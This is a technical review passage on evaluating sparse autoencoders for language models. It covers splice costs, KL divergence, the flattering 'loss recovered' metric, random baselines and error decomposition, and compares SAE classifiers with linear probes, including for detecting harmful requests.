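The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the predictions for all tokens instead of just the correct one. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) is its probability after splicing, then

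KL = sum over all tokens t of P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, splicing in the reconstruction changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is correct. The cross-entropy loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Gurnee preferred KL divergence for this reason in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024). A commenter replied that changes among the wrong tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining, though cases where the model is confidently wrong might be worth explaining.

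If the next tokens in real text occurred with exactly the probabilities in P, the two scores would be equal on average. Real text doesn't match P exactly, so a splice can change the predictions and still lower the loss. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports such drops at some layers of diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose splice lowered the loss although its KL divergence was about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE. The paper attributes the lower loss to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help with prediction. But an SAE is supposed to describe the model, including its mistakes, so better predictions are not evidence of a faithful reconstruction.

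### Why "loss recovered" flatters

Many papers convert the splice cost into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from deleting the activation, which means replacing it with zeros:

loss recovered = (deleted loss − spliced loss) / (deleted loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2, the spliced loss is 3 and the deleted loss is 13. Then the SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91 per cent. Yet the spliced model is much worse than the original, because the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) has fallen from e⁻², or 0.135, to e⁻³, or 0.050.

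The percentage is high because the baseline is so bad that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, which is better than the baseline's loss of 13. Setting the residual stream to zero removes all information about the text and also gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

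Replacing each activation with the mean activation is a milder baseline than replacing it with zeros. If that gave a loss of 8, the same splice would recover 83 per cent. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean, but *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses zeros, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) scales KL divergence against a zero baseline in the same way. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. The choice matters when someone reads 91 per cent as the share of the model's behaviour that the SAE explains.

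### The cost in training compute

Gao and colleagues suggested a more natural scale, which is the amount of compute it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss as the spliced one. Finding this amount requires a curve of loss against training compute, fitted to smaller models of the same family. Suppose, for example, that a model trained with a fraction C of the original's compute has a loss of

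1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

The original model (C = 1) has a loss of 2 nats, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.12. If splicing in the reconstruction raised the original model's loss by 0.12 nats, the spliced model would do no better than the one trained with a tenth of the compute. If deleting the activations raised the loss to 13, the same splice would still recover 98.9 per cent of the loss.

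Gao and colleagues found something similar in a real model. When they spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Yet the SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, measured against a baseline that sets the activations to zero.

On such a curve, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so the same increase in loss from splicing corresponds to a larger share of training compute for a good model than for a poor one. But the measure describes only average performance, so the spliced GPT-4 may lack different abilities from a smaller model with the same loss.

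### Splice costs in nine models

Delisle and Tan measured what their TopK SAEs with 64 active latents cost when spliced into the middle layers of nine models. The table gives losses and costs in nats. Its last two columns give the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, first over all directions and then outside the direction of greatest variance:

| Model | Original loss | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained, outside main direction |
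|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 0.04% | 33.0% |
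| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The increase in loss can be roughly converted into training compute, because the four Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text. With the SAE spliced in, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the original Pythia-1.4B. This is equivalent to losing about four fifths of its training compute. For Pythia-160M, the splice raises the loss by only about a quarter of the difference between it and Pythia-70M. These SAEs are small and were trained on little data, so better ones would probably raise the loss less.

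Explained variance is a poor guide to these costs. The Qwen SAE leaves only 0.04 per cent of the variance unexplained, but it costs more than the Gemma-2-9B SAE, which leaves 6.67 per cent. In Qwen, nearly all the variance lies along the main direction, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If w is the share of variance along the main direction, the two unexplained shares are related by

all directions ≈ (1 − w) × outside the main direction

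For Qwen, 1 − w is about 0.0011, so a 33 per cent error outside the main direction shrinks to 0.04 per cent overall. The second share doesn't reliably predict the splice's effect across models either. Llama and Pythia-6.9B have similar values, but the splice degrades Pythia more than twice as much.

The massive activations behind the main direction draw attention from later tokens, so the model needs them and an SAE cannot simply drop them. Delisle and Tan's remedy is the bypass, their name for the separate handling of the main direction described earlier. If v is that direction, the activation they splice in is

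x̂ = μ + b + Dz + (v · (x − μ))v

Here μ is the mean activation, and z is the code that the SAE computes from the activation without its component along v.

With the bypass, splicing in the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 44 per cent less in Qwen and by 1 to 11 per cent less in the other models. One reason is that the bypass frees latents for other directions. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with v. But these tokens are rare, and in GPT-2, 84 per cent of the reduction in error outside the main direction came from ordinary tokens.

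The comparison slightly favours the bypass, because it has 64 latents plus one extra number for the main direction. Delisle and Tan therefore retrained the bypass with 63 latents on four models. It kept 99 per cent of the improvement in reconstruction on Qwen and 68 to 80 per cent on the others, so the extra number explains less than a third of the gain on each model.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

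The size of a reconstruction error doesn't fully determine how much it raises the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. TopK SAEs improved more on this increase in loss than on squared error. Gurnee asked whether SAE errors point in especially harmful directions.

The experiment used GPT-2 small, SAEs with 24,576 latents, and 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced each activation x with either the SAE's reconstruction x̂ or x + εu, where ε is the distance between x and x̂ and u is a random unit vector, so both replacements had the same squared error. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random replacement did, depending on the layer. It also raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9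 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations for the gap. SAEs with an L1 penalty produce reconstructions that are too short, but shortening the original activation to the same length barely changed the predictions. A few extreme tokens did not cause the gap, since the whole distribution of KL values was higher. Gurnee also replaced the activation at a single token to test whether errors were building up across the text, which could happen because the SAE makes related mistakes at neighbouring tokens and random noise does not. The reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of random noise at that token, and at the next one in every layer except the last.

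Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each and found that many were close to the average for those vectors, while others were far worse. The size of this gap was unrelated to how common the token was. A token with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, which suggests that SAEs consistently do poorly on certain tokens in context.

One possible explanation, which Gurnee raised, is that random noise is too mild a baseline because much of it falls in directions the model ignores. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error. Suppose the later layers respond equally to a fraction r of the dimensions and ignore the rest, and the SAE's error lies entirely within that fraction. The SAE's error would then increase KL divergence by 1/r times as much as random noise of the same size. Ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require the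 later layers to use between 45 and 22 per cent of the dimensions, which is not implausible.

A commenter argued that the result might be evidence for SAEs. Later layers may compute the activation's value along many feature directions and set small values to zero, which would remove interference. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 1 typically changes the value along any one direction by about 0.04, which a threshold could filter out, whereas an error of the same length along a true feature direction changes that feature's value by 1. SAEs that had learned the right directions but slightly wrong values would therefore make more harmful errors than random ones of the same size.

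The commenter proposed changing the values of active latents slightly to see whether this did more damage than random noise at the same distance. Gurnee replied that if the theory were right, reconstructions would almost always be worse than random vectors, but many were about average.

Gurnee and another commenter also suggested that SAEs leave out some features, whereas random noise keeps every feature but blurs it a little. A sparsity penalty makes an SAE likely to omit features that are almost always active, or that are active in large groups. GPT-2's representation of a token's position in the text takes up about 20 dimensions, so an accurate reconstruction might need about 20 active latents for position alone. A sentence about Central Park could activate features for the park, New York City, the state and the country. An SAE with a tight limit on active latents has to drop some of these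 features.

### Better random baselines

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether the noise baseline explained Gurnee's result. They first replicated the result, then tried two other kinds of random direction. One was the difference between two real activations taken from other tokens. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is also a sum of features, with some of them subtracted. The other was the difference between two artificial vectors drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

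A change of the same length along either kind of direction affected the predictions much more than ordinary random noise did, and generally about as much as the SAE's error did. The match was close at layer 6 across SAEs with a range of L0 values, but it varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that SAE errors no longer look pathologically harmful.

The artificial vectors share the covariance of real activations but are not sparse sums of features, yet they had almost the same effect as differences between real activations. This fits the view that the model responds more to directions along which activations vary. If individual feature directions mattered most, as the commenter's theory holds, the real differences should have done more damage. The result doesn't rule out that theory or the idea that SAEs omit features, but neither is needed to explain most of the original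 gap.

The better baseline also weakens a common argument for SAEs, which is that latents probably match features the model uses because they affect its predictions more than random directions do. All the latent directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had larger effects than ordinary random directions. But compared with the covariance-matched directions, latents had a larger or smaller effect depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from sparser SAEs had the larger effects.

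An SAE's error damages the model's predictions about as much as adding a vector of the same length taken from unrelated activations. This comparison explains why splicing in the reconstruction does more damage than the size of the error suggests, but the damage can still be substantial.

Each real activation in GPT-2 also sits on a kind of plateau, where small changes to the activation barely affect the model's output. Sums of latents seem to lack these plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations by adding latents together. Copying the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents made the artificial activations behave more like real ones, but the plateaus were still missing. Something about how real activations combine their parts therefore matters to the model and is missing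 from a list of active latents.

### What the error contains

Gao and colleagues had noticed that the reconstruction error of ever wider SAEs seemed to level off above zero. This led Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, to study the error vector e = x − x̂ itself. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activation, and split the error in two:

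e = Bx + (e − Bx)

They call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

When an SAE has no latent for a feature, the resulting error is a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation x is 3w₁ + 2w₂, where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the SAE has no latent for w₂. The error is 2w₂, which equals (w₂ · x)w₂, so a matrix can compute it from x. If the SAE instead has the latent but leaves it inactive whenever the feature's value is below 1, the error is proportional to that value below 1 and zero above it. No matrix can reproduce that pattern exactly.

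Engels and colleagues fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The linear part explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict: a linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length across most SAEs, though less in the first and last layers. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

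Widening the SAE reduced mainly the linear part. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that an SAE with W latents leaves unexplained as

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The SAE left 31 per cent of the variance unexplained with 16,384 latents and 22 per cent with about a million. The nonlinear part stayed close to 12 per cent of the variance throughout, so the linear part fell from about 19 to 10 per cent. If these trends continue, even an extremely wide SAE would leave 18.6 per cent unexplained, about two thirds of it nonlinear. In some other layers, though, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink with width. It also shrank when more latents were active.

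Splicing the reconstruction into the model raises its loss. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction before splicing it in, and measured how much of that rise disappeared. Each part removed a share of the rise roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless noise.

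Compared with linear error, nonlinear error seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on linear error left 54 per cent. The latents from nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These differences are small but consistent with the trend with SAE width.

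The source of the nonlinear error is still unclear. The model might represent some things in a form that no sum of fixed directions captures, or the SAE might create the error by activating the wrong latents. Engels and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for better latent activations using the same dictionary. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. A weak encoder is therefore not the main cause, though a wrong dictionary still could be.

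*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from the AI Safety Camp, examined how the error affects Gemma-2-2B's ability to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers kept the latents and errors that most affected the choice and replaced everything else with averages. When they also averaged the residual-stream errors, the model became much worse at the task, more so than when they averaged the errors from attention and feed-forward layers.

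Removing the errors could do such harm just by giving later layers an unusual input. But when the researchers copied in errors from a prompt that called for the other verb form, the model's preference shifted towards that form. So at least some of the errors carried information about the sentence that the latents did not.

### High and low splice costs

The later layers perform the same computation on x̂ as on x, so the output changes only if those layers respond to a difference between the two vectors. A high splice cost therefore proves that the reconstruction lacks or distorts something the model uses, but not that the latents are wrong. As another commenter on Gurnee's post pointed out, SAEs trained on artificial data can recover the true directions and still leave some reconstruction error. A correct dictionary will also have a high splice cost if L0 is too low to include all the features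 present.

A low splice cost is weaker evidence, because the score depends only on the reconstruction, not on which latents produced it. Listing every neuron's value reconstructs an activation exactly, giving a splice cost of zero, but explains nothing. Requiring sparsity as well doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, the dictionary that absorbed "starts with E" into "elephant" reconstructed every activation exactly and was sparser than the true one. Both dictionaries would have a splice cost of zero. So would all the pairs of latents that can reconstruct a single direction.

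In experiments on verb agreement, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five latents, chosen from the 50 whose removal raised the loss most. This never worked in Pythia-1.4B. When they excluded latents partly aligned with the main direction and chose from the next most important ones, it worked in 32 per cent of cases. Both attempts used the same SAE, so the increase in loss from splicing in its reconstruction was also the same and could not have helped a researcher decide which latents to trust.

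An SAE can also lack an important feature with little effect on the average loss. If the feature occurs on one token in 100,000, and omitting it raises the loss on that token by 3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.00003 nats. A researcher who wanted to monitor a rare behaviour could therefore choose an SAE that does very well on this measure but lacks the relevant feature.

Even largely random dictionaries can score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points during training. These SAEs came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes did better, on KL divergence and on how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction was spliced in.

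## Tests against known features, random dictionaries and simple baselines

Researchers have looked for more direct tests of whether an SAE has found the true features. Low reconstruction error cannot show this, and neither can a small increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in. On artificial data, researchers can compare the SAE's latents with the features they put into the data. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, they can check whether a trained SAE beats a partly random one, or whether its latents detect a concept better than an ordinary classifier does.

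### Recovering planted features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built artificial data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. SAEs of four designs were trained on this data with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both width and sparsity matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent's direction was above 0.8.

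When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information for the other designs to find the feature directions.

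In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. The SAEs therefore described more of a typical activation than the recovery rates suggest. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory predicts that a dictionary too small for all the features will find the common ones first. Most designs missed the rare features here even though the dictionary had room for every feature.

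The features in these data overlap unusually heavily. A typical feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much as the benchmark's. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, to imitate the shortage of latents in SAEs for language models.

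They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and scored how well it detected that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier on labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs did not extract all of it. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences but produce more false positives. Stronger correlations between features increased explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents mix correlated features.

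Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a direction by construction, so SAEs' poor results on the benchmark cannot be explained by the linear representation hypothesis being false. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs. That follows for the benchmark, although the small number of latents also causes part of the shortfall. On a real language model, poor results could come from the SAE, from the hypothesis being false, or from both.

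The benchmark does not yet give a stable ranking of designs. *Sanity Checks* ranked TopK first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first among the designs they tested, which did not include TopK. The two groups used different scores. *Sanity Checks* averages over all true features, including those that no latent represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a different feature and average over the pairs, so an SAE can score well by cleanly representing only a quarter of the features.

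### Dictionaries with random parts

The second half of *Sanity Checks* uses real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents and compared them with three restricted versions. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values and training updates only the encoder. In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's directions stay random, but training updates its thresholds and the decoder. In a soft-frozen SAE, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

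The best handicapped versions came close to the trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying a labelled concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, the editing test in which Paris's country is changed to Japan. The researchers conclude that these metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they say this is not a judgment against SAEs themselves.

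Different handicapped SAEs produced these scores. The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder whose random directions the researchers drew to match the covariance of real activations, and the 0.73 comes from a soft-frozen decoder. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show the differences:

| SAE | Explained variance | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
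| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen SAE matches the trained one on editing, and it is much less random than its name suggests. A short calculation that does not appear in the paper shows why. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and a given target is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to the target has a cosine of about 0.09. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees. If the closest one turns straight towards the target, its cosine with the target rises to

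0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996 ≈ 0.67

Even a soft-frozen latent that starts at right angles to the target can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Several of the studies of agreement between runs counted two latents as the same at a cosine of 0.7, so a soft-frozen latent can come close to counting as a match for almost any feature.

The researchers correctly calculate that the probability of any latent being able to reach a given target exactly is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. A latent with a cosine of 0.67 to a feature can account for 45 per cent of the feature's squared length by itself. The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 because they had seen an ordinary SAE explain 80 per cent of the variance after 5 per cent of its training, when most of its directions had moved little from their starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86 per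 cent. This suggests that SAEs can reconstruct well before their directions settle, but not that directions so close to their starting points are still effectively random.

The researchers also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees, which by the same calculation allows a cosine of about 0.40 with a target. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the scores for classification with one latent and for editing stayed at 0.64 and 0.68. These results are stronger evidence for the researchers' case than those from the 0.8 version, although a cosine of 0.40 is still more than four times what chance alone would give.

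The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, but each still has a trained half. Interpretability and classification scores depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. Its good scores therefore show that these two metrics are weak evidence of whether the dictionary directions are right. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Classification with one latent still reached 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, partly because the test uses labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 latents, and a few of that many will track almost any concept by chance.

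Editing uses both the encoder and the decoder, and freezing either one lowered the editing score considerably. Across three layers of two language models, the researchers made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen or soft-frozen one, with three seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on classification from a single latent in 21, and on editing in 20.

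Some of the remaining ties reflect an insensitive test more than the quality of the SAEs. On Llama-3-8B, training failed for one frozen SAE, which explained none of the variance and classified concepts no better than chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing test barely separates a working SAE from a broken one on that layer, so similar scores there are not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

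### A dictionary built from known variables

Researchers can also judge an SAE by comparing it with a dictionary they build themselves for a task they understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model does this using three variables: the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary) and which of the two comes first.

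To find the direction for one value of a variable, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the average over all sentences. The reconstruction of an activation a is then

a ≈ average + u(other name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

To change Mary to Alice, researchers subtract the direction for "other name is Mary" and add the one for "other name is Alice". The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does when they copy in the activation from a sentence that contains Alice. This supervised dictionary passed the researchers' tests, so they could use it as a standard for SAEs, based on variables the model is known to rely on.

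SAE latents need not match these directions one to one, so Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose each edit. It removed one latent and added another, picking the pair that brought the activation closest to that of the changed sentence. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit removed. Without this check, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could appear to edit a single variable when the swap had replaced everything.

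When SAEs with the standard L1 penalty were trained on sentences of this type, their reconstructions preserved the model's ability to do the task, but their latents were much worse for editing than the supervised directions. This is direct evidence that an SAE can keep the information a model uses without separating the variables. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary. L1 SAEs trained on general web text did worse at both preserving the ability and editing.

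TopK's good result is encouraging, but it came from unusually favourable conditions. The researchers trained the SAEs only on sentences of this type and set k to 3 to match the three directions in each supervised reconstruction. Nobody can choose the training text and k this way when the variables are unknown.

Makelov and colleagues also tested an SAE with a frozen random decoder, and it was significantly worse at editing. This is consistent with *Sanity Checks*, where fully frozen decoders also lost much of their editing score. Their test is even harder for random directions because it allows only one latent to be removed and one added, whereas RAVEL learns which latent values to copy and can copy many at once, so a random dictionary can combine many poor directions into a good edit.

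### SAEs trained on random transformers

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of part of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), while others had random embeddings too. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

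To score interpretability, Heap and colleagues had a language model judge from each latent's description whether the latent was active on highlighted words. They measured the judge's performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. SAEs for the random models often scored about as well as those for the trained ones, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction scores were also similar.

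A random network can have interpretable latents because its input already has structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix R gives another sparse sum:

Rx = f₁(Rw₁) + f₂(Rw₂) + …

The directions change but the feature values do not. A random layer also applies nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that these can preserve or increase sparse structure. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in a whole transformer.

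Most latents from the random models responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the copy of their small transformer with shuffled weights.

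In a random transformer, the word "small" contributes a consistent direction to the activation, so an SAE latent for "small" isn't a mistake and may well match a generating direction. But the network never learned to use that direction. The result therefore counts against treating a high average interpretability score as evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues say it does not show that SAEs fail to capture such computation in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

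An average interpretability score can mislead even within one trained model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which a few uninterpretable latents do all of an SAE's reconstruction, and a great many others each respond to one pair of words. The average over latents would be high, although the interpretable ones contribute nothing to the reconstruction. The team recommends weighting each latent by how often it is active. In their own SAEs, the latents that were active more often tended to be less interpretable.

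### Classifying known concepts

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them might need less data and be less easily misled by accidental patterns than one built from the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The researchers used activations from the last token of each text, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with five methods that use the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

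Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some apparent wins by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task by its score on separate validation data, first from the five ordinary methods alone and then with the SAE classifiers added. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't meaningfully improve results when training examples were few or one class was rare. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, one SAE classifier did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

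Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for SAEs when the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* partly reproduced this result. SAE classifiers beat ordinary classifiers on 2.2 per cent of tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when only the SAE classifiers could use the whole text. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to.

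The SAE classifiers also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations, because it was inactive on the French phrase. The latent detects the concept poorly, but it may still describe the model accurately. If Gemma has one feature for the English phrase and another for the idea of a living room in any language, a latent for the first should be inactive on the French phrase.

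Latents did better on a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. The researchers trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the corrected ones. A single latent for ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as logistic regression. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences with wrong labels, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. A classifier that uses only one latent can't easily fit the errors in its training labels, and the researchers had hoped to find this kind of advantage more widely.

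### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a similar test on a problem closer to practical use, recognising when someone asks a chat model for help with something harmful. Their classifiers also used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, in its chat version. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some of the harmless requests contained harmful text, for example by asking how many words a dangerous prompt has. The final test used requests from different sources, jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen, and new harmless tasks built around harmful text.

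A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data, and more than 0.999 on the new kinds of request. The best single latent was much worse. With about 20 latents, SAE classifiers fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on similar requests, but they remained clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the linear probe to learn accidental regularities and the sparse classifier to generalise better.

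Some of the information was already missing from the SAE's reconstruction. When a linear probe used the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC fell by 0.002 on similar requests and by 0.048 on the new ones. This comparison didn't restrict the probe to a few latents, so such a limit cannot explain the loss.

The comparison was slightly biased against the SAEs, because the team had used them to help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the classifiers it compared. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned those differences and generalised less well.

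After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, though they did not conclude that SAEs are useless. They also doubted that a crisp set of "true concepts" exists.

### What a failed task says about features

In SynthSAEBench, the classifiers detect true features, so a latent that does worse than a supervised probe captures the feature imperfectly. Harmful intent, by contrast, is a category that people defined, and a perfect SAE would have a single latent for it only if the model has a single feature for it. Smith and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because the concept is not a simple function of a few features, because the SAE learned the relevant features badly or missed some of them, or because its latents represent accidental patterns as well as the relevant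 ones. They cannot distinguish between these explanations from their experiment, and they suspect a mixture.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is an informal account of the work in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by two of its researchers, Subhash and Josh. A commenter there argued that even an ideal SAE, with one latent for every feature and no reconstruction error, could do worse than an ordinary classifier in that study. The model may not represent the concept as a direction at the chosen layer, in which case the classifier can still combine many weakly related features. Or the concept may be made up of many features. If it is the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance, a dense probe can learn the whole sum, but the sum of any 16 of them has a correlation of only √(16/100), or 0.4, with the total.

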